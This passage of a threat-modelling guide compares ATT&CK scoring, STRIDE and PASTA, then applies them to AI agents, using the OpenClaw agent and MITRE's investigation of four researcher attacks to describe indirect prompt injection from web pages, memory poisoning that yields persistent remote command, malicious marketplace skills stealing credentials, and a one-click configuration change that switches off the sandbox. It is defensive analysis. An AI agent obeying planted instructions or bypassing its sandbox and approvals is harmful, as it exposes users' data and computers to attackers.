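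They use the scores to sort techniques into broad groups and warn against treating them as an exact ranking. The evidence scores are especially too fragile for that. In their table, they give two techniques a point for a recently disclosed vulnerability, but they write in their notes that none of the Azure vulnerabilities they found relate to these techniques. Without that point, modifying the authentication process has an evidence score of 1. They also found no recent campaign against Azure, so in practice no technique could earn more than 3 of the 6 points. Several points also expire after 30 or 90 days, so a team that repeats the exercise a few months later could get different scores for the same system.

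A larger difficulty is that each score applies to a single technique, and only two of the theory points concern choke points. Account discovery scores 3 and 2, but an attacker may have to do it before stealing a more valuable account. Teams should therefore put the scores back on the tree before deciding what to fix.

The last step is to compare the techniques with the defences that Azure offers. The guide lists 14 ways Azure's features protect against brute force or detect it. It lists only one for modifying the authentication process, and that one provides only partial detection. This comparison is more useful than the scores alone because it points the team to a technique with strong theoretical support and little defence. However, the list of Azure's features dates from 2021 and uses version 8.2 of ATT&CK, while the rest of the example uses version 14.1. A real team would have to check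 what Azure offers now.

### Shostack's shorter way

Shostack's blog review *MITRE ATT&CK: Threat Model Thursday* describes a faster method that he has taught for many years. MITRE's team first analyses the diagram with an attack tree or a similar method and then looks for matching ATT&CK techniques. Shostack skips the first step and asks where in the diagram delivery, exploitation and installation could happen.

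At the clinic, the answers are the contact form, the document viewer and the laptop. A team could find them in a few minutes at a whiteboard, without researching criminal groups. The three questions would miss the saved password, because they come from the kill chain, which has no stage for stealing credentials. Shostack also uses ATT&CK's column headings this way, and asking where credential access could happen would cover credential theft. His questions produce a list of places, so the team still has to record the attacker's position before and after each step to know which steps connect. For a small system, his questions and a table of positions are probably enough, and the team can add MITRE's evidence layers later if it has too many paths to deal with.

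Shostack finds it hard to argue with the distinction between theory and evidence, but he objects that whether something "has not happened" depends on how specifically one describes it. Attackers have impersonated users and altered data many times, though perhaps never on a given system. He asks whether a team should wait until a certain group uses an exploit before giving it high priority.

The AMPS example has the problem he describes. Its table lists brute force under both theory and evidence, but lists password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts) under theory only. Password spraying is a kind of brute force, so the table counts the same attack as observed under its general name but not its specific one.

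In an update to the post, Shostack reports that the MITRE team pointed out the value of covering what attackers are actually doing, which he acknowledges he had seemed to discount. He had already granted in the original post that defenders should probably deal with any technique attackers are using. The team also told him that he had confused tactics with techniques.

MITRE's process still gives a plausible attack medium priority when there is no evidence of it. But the makers of a new kind of device will have little evidence about any attack on it, so they could easily put off dealing with a serious problem. Schechter and colleagues recognise that newer technology may have less evidence available, and they let any team adjust the thresholds that separate high scores from low ones. It seems best to use evidence to decide which paths to examine first, but not to discard a path because nobody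 has reported one of its steps.

The right order of work also depends on who controls the system. Shostack thinks it makes sense for a company to start with observed techniques if it assembles its system from bought products. A company that builds its own technology has other options, such as first fixing whatever will be hardest to change later.

### STRIDE and PASTA on the same diagram

STRIDE and PASTA are older methods that can start from the same data-flow diagram. STRIDE is an acronym for six kinds of threat. *Threat Modeling*, a survey of twelve methods (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018), reports that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg invented STRIDE in 1999 and that Microsoft adopted it in 2002.

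| Threat | Meaning | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | An outsider logs in to the database as the administrator |
| Tampering | Changing data without permission | Someone alters a patient's record |
| Repudiation | Denying an action | The administrator deletes a record and nobody can prove it |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to someone who should not have it | The laptop gives up the saved password |
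| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Someone fills the portal's storage with attachments |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining permissions one should not have | A document runs code on the laptop |

In the version called STRIDE per element, the analyst considers only the threats that apply to each kind of element in the diagram. All six apply to processes, which are running programs. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to data flows and data stores, and spoofing and repudiation apply to people and outside systems. A simple diagram of the clinic might have 2 processes, 3 data stores, 4 data flows and 2 kinds of people, which gives (2 × 6) + (3 × 3) + (4 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 37 possible threats. Shevchenko and colleagues point out that the number can grow rapidly as a system becomes more complex.

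This list contains every step of the attack on the clinic, but as separate items. The viewer is open to elevation of privilege, the saved passwords to disclosure, the administrator to spoofing and the database to disclosure. The list does not show that each step makes the next possible. Hernan and colleagues, who describe STRIDE as Microsoft used it, recognise that one threat can lead to another but advise analysts not to get too caught up in tracing the consequences. They also concede that a system may be insecure even if each component is safe by itself. Using STRIDE also leads the clinic to consider full storage and untraceable deletions, which an analyst looking only for ways to steal records would miss.

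PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, has seven stages. Tony UcedaVélez developed it in 2012.

| Stage | What the clinic would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Work out what a theft of records would cost and which privacy laws apply |
| 2. Technical scope | List the portal, laptop and database, and the software they depend on |
| 3. Decomposition | Draw the data-flow diagram and trust boundaries |
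| 4. Threat analysis | Find out who attacks clinics and how |
| 5. Vulnerability analysis | Look for weaknesses, including the three that the review found |
| 6. Attack modelling | Join the weaknesses in an attack tree |
| 7. Risk and impact | Estimate the likely loss and choose repairs |

Unlike STRIDE, PASTA produces an attack path to the clinic's records and an estimate of what their theft would cost. The team doesn't build attack trees until the sixth stage, when it already knows the system's weaknesses and can leave out branches that depend on weaknesses it doesn't have. But if the team runs out of time after the fifth stage, it will have threats and weaknesses with no attack paths connecting them.

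ATT&CK usually enters PASTA at the fourth stage, according to *Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling*, a paper from UcedaVélez's company, VerSprite. *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a University of Wisconsin course text, notes that focusing on known threats at this stage can miss attacks that depend on a system's unusual design, though teams can add them.

STRIDE is the better choice for developers who are still designing a component, especially if they have little security experience. The team can still change the design easily at that stage, and Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, describes the per-element version as practical for non-experts. Microsoft also recommends STRIDE for novices, but warns that it is no substitute for thinking like an attacker. STRIDE works best with a data-flow diagram, because a cloud provider's architecture diagram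 may not show which elements are processes and which are data stores.

PASTA makes more sense for an established system that is valuable enough to justify the effort, particularly if managers want to compare the cost of repairs with the likely loss. VerSprite, which has an interest in promoting the method, admits that the full version takes a lot of work. It thinks a small team with many systems is unlikely to complete every part for each one, and notes that PASTA's documentation doesn't define a minimum version.

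A table of tactics suits an existing system when the main question is how far an intruder could get. It can also build on the other methods. *Turn Your Threat Model to Supermodel with ATT&CK* (Schechter, 2024) suggests using STRIDE in place of the attack tree in MITRE's process. The clinic could similarly add the intruder's position before and after each threat to its STRIDE list.

### Where the procedure breaks down

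The most basic problem is an outdated diagram. If the clinic's diagram was drawn before the administrator began reading messages on the laptop, it shows no connection between the portal and the laptop. Even a careful analyst will be unable to link the Initial Access and Execution entries, and will wrongly conclude that the database is safe from outsiders. VerSprite warns that architecture documents are very often out of date in companies that develop software quickly, and that careful analysis later can't make up for this.

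Hernan and colleagues give rules for catching such errors. Every data store should have someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it, and data should never move without a process to carry it. In their example, a company collects sales figures in a database, but the first diagram shows nobody reading them. At the clinic, the first rule would lead an analyst to ask who reads the attachments that the portal stores. The administrator reads them on the laptop, and that is the missing connection.

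Skipping a tactic also breaks attack paths. If an analyst leaves out Credential Access because the laptop holds no patient records, the model will have no step linking an outsider's control of the laptop to the database, which needs a password. Writing down why each skipped tactic seems irrelevant makes this mistake easier to spot, because the absence of patient records has no bearing on where an attacker could steal a password.

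A scope that is too narrow causes similar gaps, and these are harder to avoid because every analysis needs limits. Microsoft advises teams to concentrate on the system they are developing and whatever connects to it directly. It also lists assumptions to question, including that cloud services are trustworthy, that open-source software contains no malicious code and that everyone who logs in means well. If the clinic's analysis leaves out the company that maintains the portal, it will miss an attack that begins with a stolen maintenance account, and if it leaves out the staff, it will miss a phone call that persuades the administrator to reveal a password.

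The clinic can deal with this without analysing its supplier's whole business. It can add "controls the supplier's maintenance account" to the table as a starting position, without explaining how the attacker got there, and trace what the attacker could do from there. "Knows the administrator's password" can be another starting position. Hernan and colleagues similarly treat the salespeople's computers as outside the system and assume that an attacker there can do anything.

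## The same procedure on an AI agent

An analyst can work through the tactics for an AI agent in the same way as for the clinic's portal and laptop. But many of the answers change, because some steps that would otherwise need a software flaw or a stolen password need only a piece of text.

### What an agent's architecture makes easier

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on in a single stretch of text called its context. This makes Initial Access and Execution easier. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) compare prompt injection with SQL injection, which has the same underlying cause. They argue that SQL injection mostly harms the database, whereas an injected prompt can use any tool or permission that the application gives the model. An injected prompt can also reach the model as an image or a sound recording.

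If the clinic's administrator uses an AI agent to sort the messages from the contact form, the Execution entry moves from the viewer to the agent, and updating the viewer no longer breaks the attack path.

An agent also usually acts with its user's privileges. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a presentation from NVIDIA's red team, counts an application as an agent if its AI uses delegated authorisation to act as the user. Someone who controls the agent's choices can therefore often skip Privilege Escalation, and Credential Access, Collection and Exfiltration all become easier. Brodt and colleagues repeat developer Simon Willison's three conditions for data theft: the agent reads untrusted content, has access to sensitive data, and can communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of these blocks the theft, but an agent that answers email needs all three to do its job.

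The attacker may still have to jailbreak the model, which means getting round its training to refuse harmful requests. Brodt and colleagues treat jailbreaking as an agent's equivalent of Privilege Escalation. It isn't always necessary, because the request may look like an ordinary task for an assistant, such as forwarding a document.

Memory makes Persistence easier because it carries content from one session to the next. Brodt and colleagues distinguish two ways planted instructions can survive. Instructions in an old email or document take effect only when the agent retrieves that item again, so the attacker has to wait for a relevant question. Instructions in the agent's long-term memory enter every later session. *Every Component Passed Review* (2026), a set of slides from the TROOPERS security conference, describes trust in memory as uncertain for this reason. Persistence can in turn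 lead to Command and Control. In an October 2024 demonstration, instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory made it repeatedly fetch new commands from a public website.

Many agents also accept extensions written by strangers. This makes Initial Access easier, because the user installs the attacker's extension voluntarily. If the extension contains code that runs whenever the agent starts, installing it also gives the attacker Execution and Persistence.

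Finally, an agent may respond differently to the same input at different times. Dark Reading's *Nvidia Embraces LLMs & Commonsense Cybersecurity Strategy* treats this as an advantage for defenders, since attacks on AI systems are less dependable than some conventional exploits, which work almost every time. Variation therefore makes most individual steps harder for the attacker, but it helps with Defense Evasion, which ATLAS still treated as a single tactic in February 2026. A filter or refusal that stopped an attack once may not stop it again, and an attacker who can easily send more messages can keep trying. For steps like this, the table of positions should record how often the step succeeds.

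These features also make the data-flow diagram harder to draw. Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride* points out that an agent is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor all at once, so it is unclear which STRIDE threats apply to it. One solution is to draw the model, its memory and its tools as separate elements. The flows also may not be fixed. According to Lynch and Harang, the designer of an application that makes a set chain of calls to a model knows the entire data flow in advance. When the model chooses the next call, the diagram has to include every tool it could use.

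### OpenClaw's boundaries and flows

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people use through messaging services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. It can browse the web and run commands on a computer, and users can extend it with skills, which are add-ons from a marketplace called ClawHub. Its community publishes a threat model based on ATLAS. The version of 4 February, OpenClaw's *MITRE ATLAS framework* (2026), describes each threat in full. The current version, OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, keeps the same 22 threats but updates the defences. Both versions are labelled 1.0-draft, so citations should include a date.

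The diagram has five trust boundaries.

| Trust boundary | What crosses it | Main protection in the current version |
|---|---|---|
| Channel access | Messages from outside | A gateway that receives all messages and checks pairing codes, approved senders and passwords |
| Session isolation | Messages on their way to the agent | A separate session for each combination of agent, channel and sender |
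| Tool execution | Commands that the agent wants to run | A sandbox by default, or approval for commands that run directly on the computer |
| External content | Web pages, emails and automatic notifications | Markers around the content and a security notice to the model |
| Supply chain | Skills from ClawHub | A minimum account age of 14 days, automatic scans and review by a language model |

The project draws these boundaries one above another, with arrows from the messaging services at the top to ClawHub at the bottom, but an attacker doesn't have to cross them in that order. Someone who plants instructions on a web page starts at the external-content boundary and never goes through the checks on senders, while someone who publishes a skill starts at the supply-chain boundary.

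The project also lists six data flows.

| Flow | From | To | Data | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Messaging service | Gateway | User messages | Encryption and a list of approved senders |
| F2 | Gateway | Agent | Routed messages | Session isolation |
| F3 | Agent | Tools | Instructions to tools | Policies on tool use |
| F4 | Agent | Outside websites | Requests for web pages | Blocking of internal network addresses |
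| F5 | ClawHub | Agent | Skill code | Moderation and scanning |
| F6 | Agent | Messaging service | Replies | Output filtering |

The list has no flow for the web page returned to the agent after a request, although an indirect prompt injection would arrive in that page. The protection on F4 controls only where the agent may send requests, so it doesn't cover returned pages. The project does deal with returned content at the external-content boundary, so this is mostly an omission from the list.

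A more serious gap is that the agent's long-term memory appears in neither the boundaries nor the flows. Hernan and colleagues' rule is that every data store needs a writer and a reader. An analyst who drew the memory and applied this rule would find that web pages, users and skills can all write to it.

### The project's three attack chains

The project joins some of its threats into three short chains. Tracing the attacker's position through them shows that they leave out some steps.

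| Chain | Starting position | Steps the project lists | Steps it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious skill to stolen credentials | An account that can publish on ClawHub | Publish a malicious skill, get it past moderation, harvest credentials | A user installs the skill, and the credentials reach the attacker |
| Prompt injection to command execution | Permission to message the agent | Inject a prompt, bypass command approval, run commands | Getting that permission, and escaping the sandbox if there is one |
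| Poisoned web content to data sent out | A page that the agent will read | Plant instructions, have the agent follow them and send data out | The agent gains access to data worth stealing |

The skill chain has become harder to complete since February, when ClawHub's moderation only checked a skill's name, description and file paths against a few simple patterns. The scans now cover the code as well. Depending on the operator's settings, a language model also reviews each skill, and VirusTotal, which runs antivirus engines on files, can check it. These defences all act before anyone installs the skill. OpenClaw's *Persistence (AML.TA0006)* acknowledges that skills still run with the agent's privileges and without a sandbox, so a skill that gets through can harvest credentials about as easily as before.

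For the command-execution chain, the answer depends on the user's settings. The February version described the sandbox as optional and recommended making it the default, and the current diagram shows it as the default. The diagram associates command approval with agents that run directly on the computer, where the chain works as the project describes. In a sandbox, the attacker's commands run inside a container, and the attacker must escape it before harming the rest of the computer. An analyst should give these two cases separate entries.

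A successful injection puts the attacker's instructions in the agent's context, whether the attacker typed them or planted them on a web page. The first step of the web-content chain therefore also leads to the second step of the command-execution chain, giving a path from a poisoned page to commands on the user's computer. This path is attractive to an attacker because it doesn't require permission to message the agent. The project doesn't list it, although the security company HiddenLayer had demonstrated something very close to it the day before the February version.

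In the web-content chain, the agent can send data to any outside address because the existing protection blocks only internal ones. The project recommends a list of permitted addresses, which would block the chain's last step even if the model followed the planted instructions. However, the data could still leave through a permitted site or a chat message.

### MITRE's investigation

MITRE (2026) started from four recent attacks rather than from the architecture. It mapped their steps to ATLAS and recorded which feature of OpenClaw had allowed each one. It published the results on 9 February, five days after the project's threat model.

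In the case from 25 January, anyone could reach hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces over the internet. A security researcher read credentials for connected services from the agent's configuration file, then used the chat interface to invoke the agent's skills and gained full control of the container it ran in. In the case from 26 January, researchers published a skill containing a hidden harmful prompt that could run code on a user's computer. They also exploited flaws in the marketplace to make the skill look trustworthy. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but it is unclear from its summary how many came from real users.

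The other two cases began with a web page. On 1 February, a researcher reported that a single click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The page made the browser send requests to the gateway on the same machine, and those requests changed the agent's settings. With confirmation switched off and the sandbox bypassed, the attacker could run commands directly on the computer. In HiddenLayer's demonstration of 3 February, a web page imitated the markers that structure the model's input and caused the agent to run a script. The script planted instructions to appear in the agent's later system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives at the start of its work. The attacker could then send new commands from a remote server.

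All four cases that MITRE calls incidents were the work of researchers, so they are good evidence that the paths work but weaker evidence of what criminals will choose. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, reports that the team also looked for choke points among the techniques.

MITRE claims to have discovered seven new techniques "unique to OpenClaw". Its table lists 14 techniques without marking which seven are new. Some are plainly old, including prompt injection and drive-by compromise, in which visiting a web page is enough to start an attack. MITRE also writes that researchers or attackers had already used all the techniques elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that seven are unique to one product. The claim is best read as meaning that the seven are new to the catalogue.

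The weaknesses that MITRE records beside the techniques are more useful than the count, because they identify things a designer could change. For example, MITRE attributes context poisoning to OpenClaw's memory, which stores web pages, user commands and skill output in the same form, with no trust level or expiry date. A defender who knows only the technique might try to filter out harmful text, but knowing the weakness suggests labelling each memory with its source and stopping the agent from acting on memories that came from strangers.

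### Where the two accounts differ

| Tactic | Threats in the project's table | Weaknesses in MITRE's table |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanning for exposed gateways; finding accounts that an agent runs | No entry |
| Initial Access | Intercepting a pairing code; impersonating an approved sender; stealing tokens | The agent follows instructions in search results, messages and skills; skills have all its privileges |
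| Execution | Direct and indirect prompt injection; manipulating a tool's settings; bypassing command approval | The same mixing of instructions with content; harmful material behind links |
| Persistence | Malicious skills; poisoned updates; changed configuration | Memory keeps everything in the same form, whatever its source |
| Privilege Escalation | No entry | Commands can run outside the container |
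| Defense Evasion | Getting past ClawHub's moderation; escaping the markers around outside content | Outside content can switch off the agent's security features |
| Credential Access | No entry | One agent can reach files, credentials and the network with no approval in between |
| Discovery | Listing the agent's tools; drawing data out of a session | No entry |
| Collection and Exfiltration | Sending data out by web request or message; harvesting credentials | Untrusted memories influence which tools the agent uses; sending data out needs no approval |
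| Impact | Running commands; exhausting resources; sending offensive messages | Destructive commands need no approval |

The project's table has no rows for Privilege Escalation or Credential Access. It lists token theft under Initial Access and credential harvesting by a skill under Exfiltration, so nobody working through it would ask where in the whole diagram an attacker could find a credential. That question would have led to the configuration file and to everyone who can reach it, including someone who finds an exposed control interface.

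The missing Privilege Escalation row matters more, because the table has no threat in which an attacker escapes the sandbox. The command-execution chain needs that step now that a sandbox is the default. The gap may persist because OpenClaw's contributor guide sorts threats into eight categories that match the table's rows. A contributor who found a way out of the sandbox would have to file it under something else.

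None of the project's three Persistence threats involves planting text in the agent's memory either, although HiddenLayer's attack depended on instructions that stayed with the agent. The project does list changes to the agent's configuration, but rates the remaining risk as medium because the attacker would need local access. In the one-click attack, the attacker had no prior access to the machine and changed the configuration through a link, using the local access of the user's own browser. The current version still bases its rating on the need for local access.

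MITRE's table has gaps too, partly because it covers only the techniques MITRE considered new or notable. It omits Reconnaissance, although the case of 25 January began with a search for exposed interfaces, and Command and Control, although the fourth case is named after it. The two accounts also seem to disagree about approvals. MITRE writes that destructive commands need no approval, while the project lists command approval as an existing defence. Both could be right under different settings, but MITRE does not say which settings it assumed.

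### Labels that fit badly

The project assigns its 22 threats to nine ATLAS labels, several of which describe something other than the threat.

| Threat | The project's label | Problem | A closer label in MITRE's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing tokens from configuration files | AI Model Inference API Access | The attacker gains credentials, which may open much more than the model | Credentials from AI Agent Configuration |
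| Changing the agent's configuration | Supply Chain: Data | The attacker edits the agent's own settings and no supplier is involved | Modify AI Agent Configuration |
| Sending data out by web request | Collection | This is the name of a tactic, and it covers gathering data, not removing it | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool |
| Running commands on the user's computer | Erode AI Model Integrity | The model stays as it was and the computer suffers the damage | AI Agent Tool Invocation |
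| Bypassing command approval | Craft Adversarial Data | The attacker deceives an ordinary software check, not a model | None |

The labels for prompt injection and the supply-chain label for malicious skills fit well. Most of the bad fits occur where the attacker uses the agent's tools, files or settings. ATLAS began as a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning models, so people who map an agent to ATLAS's older techniques will tend to describe everything as an attack on the model. MITRE started adding techniques for agents in late 2025, but the current version of the threat model keeps all nine labels from February.

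A bad label doesn't invalidate a threat, since the project also describes each threat in words, but it misleads anyone who uses it to look up defences. Someone searching for ways to protect a model's integrity will find little about stopping an agent from running commands. MITRE's suggestions for agents include restricting their tools and requiring a person to approve certain actions.

### What counts as a vulnerability

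The threat model is also hard to reconcile with the project's rules on vulnerability reports. Direct prompt injection has the highest priority in the threat model, and indirect injection has the next highest. OpenClaw's February 2026 security policy put all prompt injection attacks out of scope for reports, but in that month's threat model, nothing was explicitly out of scope.

The rules are now less sweeping. They exclude a chain that relies only on prompt injection and does not bypass a security boundary. They also exclude exposure to the public internet, which is how MITRE's first case began.

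There is a reasonable argument for keeping the two documents separate. A threat model should record what can happen to users. Outsiders use the rules for reports to learn what the maintainers will treat as a bug. No patch will make a language model reliably ignore planted instructions, so if the maintainers accepted every successful injection as a vulnerability, they could spend all their time on reports they could not resolve.

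An attack path can consist entirely of permitted actions. In the web-content chain, the agent reads a page it is allowed to read and contacts an address it is allowed to contact. The project's report rules might therefore exclude a report that demonstrates the whole chain, even though the project lists that chain as critical. A user who read only the rules could easily conclude that the project considers the danger minor.

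Plugins, which run inside the gateway's own process, raise a similar problem. GitLab's *OpenClaw plugin runtime command execution is part of trusted plugin boundary* (2026), an entry in a security advisory database, records that OpenClaw treats plugins as trusted code, so the design allows them to run commands on the user's computer. An analyst still has to include "wrote a plugin that the user installed" as a starting position, because an attacker could have written one.

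### Other sequences for attacks on AI

Brodt and colleagues propose a kill chain for promptware, meaning prompts that behave like malicious software. It follows the attacker's goals through seven stages. Unlike in Lockheed Martin's kill chain, reconnaissance comes after entry, because the attacker can use the injected prompt to find out what tools and files the model has. Attackers can skip or combine stages, but Command and Control depends on Persistence, because the attacker has nothing to command once the injected instructions are gone.

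They apply the stages to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. They report in the abstract that at least 21 of these went through four or more stages, but in the introduction they give the figure as at least 15. Their table supports the higher figure. They find that attacks have covered more stages over time, from two or three in 2023 to as many as five in later cases. This probably reflects what agents can now do, but many of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, who have reason to look for more elaborate attacks than those already published.

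NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, from 2025, divides an attack into five stages: recon, poison, hijack, persist and impact. A loop lets the attacker repeat the process or move to new targets. In its example, a company's assistant answers questions using a database that includes comments from a public forum. The attacker posts a comment with hidden instructions, and the system adds it to the database. When another user asks about the comment's topic, the model reads the comment and puts confidential documents into a web address. The user's browser then contacts the address, which sends the documents to the attacker. The comment stays in the database, so the attack persists without extra work.

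NVIDIA gives defences for every stage. Its best suggestion for this example is to process public comments and confidential documents in separate calls to the model, so that a hijacked model would have nothing confidential to send. The same separation would help with OpenClaw's web-content chain, which has almost the same form, but it would be harder to arrange because users expect the agent to combine information from many sources.

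MAESTRO instead organises the analysis by the system's layers. Huang's *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (2025), published by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, divides an agent's surroundings into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. The analyst breaks the system down into these layers, then looks for threats within each layer and, after that, threats that cross from one to another. The remaining steps are risk assessment, planning of defences and monitoring. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released for open peer review in June, raises the number of layers to ten.

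The security organisation OWASP takes a similar approach in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies OWASP's existing list of threats to systems of several cooperating agents. *Reference for Repeatable Agentic AI Threat Modeling*, an adaptation of the guide, organises those threats by MAESTRO's layers. The guide's examples include an agent that handles expense claims. A note in the adaptation describes its case studies as plausible scenarios, not real incidents.

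| Sequence | What it follows | What it would miss on OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Promptware kill chain | Attacker goals | Attacks that don't begin with a prompt, such as reading credentials through an exposed interface |
| NVIDIA's AI kill chain | Attacker goals | Theft of tokens or pairing codes, and escape from the sandbox |
| MAESTRO | System layers | The order of steps in most attack paths |
| OWASP's guide | Threats by system layer | The order of steps, and some ways in which agents delegate work unsafely |

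Brodt and colleagues exclude conventional software exploits from promptware. On OpenClaw, this rules out the one-click attack, which changed the agent's settings through the browser without prompt injection. It also excludes a skill whose code directly reads the user's credentials. NVIDIA's stages have a similar limit because they begin with data that the attacker can get into the model. Both sequences work well for HiddenLayer's attack, but an analyst who used either one alone would understand prompt injection on OpenClaw much better than the rest of its security.

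*OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) provides a direct test of MAESTRO. Huang applied the method to OpenClaw's code in February and found 39 threats, compared with the project's 22. Several are missing from the project's table, including poisoned memories, sandbox escape, logs that an intruder could alter, and the lack of any system for detecting unusual behaviour. Most of these are standing weaknesses in a component, which a layer-by-layer search is good at finding.

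The result covers paths in much less depth, and Huang gives only one chain that crosses layers. In it, an attacker compromises the gateway, reaches the stored conversations, alters them to manipulate the model, takes control of sub-agents and spreads to other agents. This path is plausible, and the project's own model has nothing like it. But Huang lists prompt injection through chat messages and uploaded files, not through web pages that the agent fetches, so his threats don't include the first step of the project's web-content chain.

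He also names the gateway's default of accepting connections only from its own computer as a defence against outsiders. That default is sensible, but the one-click attack got round it through a browser on the same computer. An analyst who had asked which attacker positions would meet the condition "can connect from this computer" might have thought of the browser.

*Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) identifies further gaps in the OWASP guide, including unsafe delegation and covert coordination between agents. Delegation matters for OpenClaw because OpenClaw can start sub-agents with different permissions. A poisoned page might reach a sub-agent with few tools, which then passes the page's instructions to one with more. A table of positions would need separate entries for each agent and would include the messages between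 agents as steps the attacker can use.

Layers and attacker goals work best together. Checking MAESTRO's data layer would have reminded the OpenClaw project to put memory in its diagram. Going through the tactics would then have led the project to ask what an attacker gains by writing to memory, and which later session would act on what was written.

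## Attack trees, attack graphs and the ranking of paths

Going through the tactics usually produces more attack paths than a team can fix or test at once. Attack trees and attack graphs let analysts combine the paths and compare them to find which fix would help most.

### What an attack tree means

An attack tree divides the attacker's goal into smaller goals, joined by AND if the attacker must achieve all of them and by OR if any one is enough. The leaves are steps that the analyst doesn't divide further. In Schneier's example, an attacker who wants to open a safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly so that it is easy to open later. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which needs an AND because the attacker has to listen in and also get the owner to say the combination aloud.

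According to Mantel and Probst (2019), researchers criticised Schneier for leaving the exact meaning of a tree unclear, and several later papers supplied formal definitions. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, define the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it allows, where an attack is a collection of leaves that together achieve the goal. The analyst finds this set from the bottom up:

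- A leaf allows one attack, which consists of that leaf alone.
- An OR allows every attack that any of its branches allows.
- An AND allows every combination of one attack from each branch.

Suppose a burglar has to open a door and either steal the key, force the lock or pick the lock. The attack tree then contains three possible attacks: {steal key, open door}, {force lock, open door} and {pick lock, open door}.

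Two trees are equivalent if they allow the same attacks, even if they look different, as they might when two teams group the same steps under different headings. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that analysts need only two rules, each of which also works in reverse, to turn any tree into any equivalent one. The first rule merges an AND into the AND above it, and the second splits an AND that contains an OR into separate ANDs.

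This definition does not order the steps within an attack, so a tree is not quite a set of attack paths. The analyst has to add the order, for example from a table of attacker positions. Mantel and Probst mention later kinds of tree that have an ordered AND or include defences.

### Calculating with a tree

If an analyst gives each leaf a value, they can calculate the value of the goal. The rule depends on what the value measures.

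| Value | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the attack is possible | Possible if every branch is possible | Possible if any branch is possible |
| Attacker's least cost | Add the costs | Take the lowest cost |
| Least skill the attacker needs | Take the highest skill | Take the lowest skill |
| Probability of success, for independent steps | Multiply the probabilities | 1 − Π(1 − p) |

In the last row, p is the probability that a branch succeeds, and Π means multiplying over all branches. The formula is one minus the probability that every branch fails.

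Schneier uses the cost of attacks to show what a defence is worth. In his example, the cheapest way to open a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, which costs $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, the bribe needed might rise to $80,000, but the attacker can instead hire thugs to threaten them for $60,000. Money spent on raising the bribe above $60,000 is therefore wasted until the owner also defends against threats.

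Which value is useful also depends on the attacker. Schneier points out that bored graduate students are unlikely to bribe or blackmail anyone, whereas organised criminals may pay for expensive attacks and risk prison. Paths in the same tree can therefore rank differently for different attackers.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An attacker wants to steal data from someone who uses OpenClaw, the AI agent described earlier. The attacker can try a poisoned web page or a malicious skill. An AND joins the three steps in each path, and an OR joins the two paths.

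| Path | First step | Second step | Third step | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned web page | The agent fetches the page: 0.5 | It follows the planted instruction: 0.2 | The data leaves: 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Malicious skill | The skill passes moderation: 0.1 | The user installs it: 0.3 | It can read credentials: 0.9 | 0.027 |

If the attacker tries both paths, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (0.92 × 0.973) = 0.105. If they can try only one, they will choose the web page, which succeeds with a probability of 0.08.

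The defenders have the resources for only one of two repairs. An allowlist, which limits the agent to approved outside addresses, cuts the probability that data leaves from 0.8 to 0.1. A sandbox for skills cuts the probability that a skill can read credentials from 0.9 to 0.1.

| Repair | Web page | Skill | Either succeeds | Expected harm if stolen credentials are ten times worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
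| None | 0.08 | 0.027 | 0.105 | 0.35 |
| Allowlist | 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.28 |
| Skill sandbox | 0.08 | 0.003 | 0.083 | 0.11 |

The allowlist is better at preventing theft, but the sandbox results in much lower expected harm, shown in the last column. Expected harm is the sum of each path's probability times its harm, counting a theft through the web page as one unit and a theft of credentials as ten. The sandbox becomes the better choice once stolen credentials do about three times as much harm as a theft through the web page.

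OpenClaw recommends both repairs but puts the skill sandbox in its most urgent group and the allowlist in the next. That order makes sense if stolen credentials do much more harm, although the project does not calculate this.

A probability per attempt means little unless the analyst also estimates how many attempts the attacker can make. If the attacker makes ten independent attempts with poisoned pages, each with a 0.08 chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 0.57.

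### When steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities along a path is correct even if the steps are related, as long as each one is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. The 0.2 in the example should therefore be how often the agent follows planted instructions on pages it has already fetched. Analysts who estimate each step separately and forget this condition can easily get the wrong product.

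Dependence between the two paths makes little difference. However they are related, the probability that at least one succeeds must lie between 0.08, the higher of the two paths' success probabilities, and 0.107, their sum.

The reason behind a success rate makes a large difference when an attack is repeated. Suppose the agent follows a planted instruction 20% of the time because one agent in five always follows it and the others never do. Ten attempts will almost certainly succeed against a vulnerable agent and will fail against any other, so the overall probability of success is 0.20 instead of 0.57.

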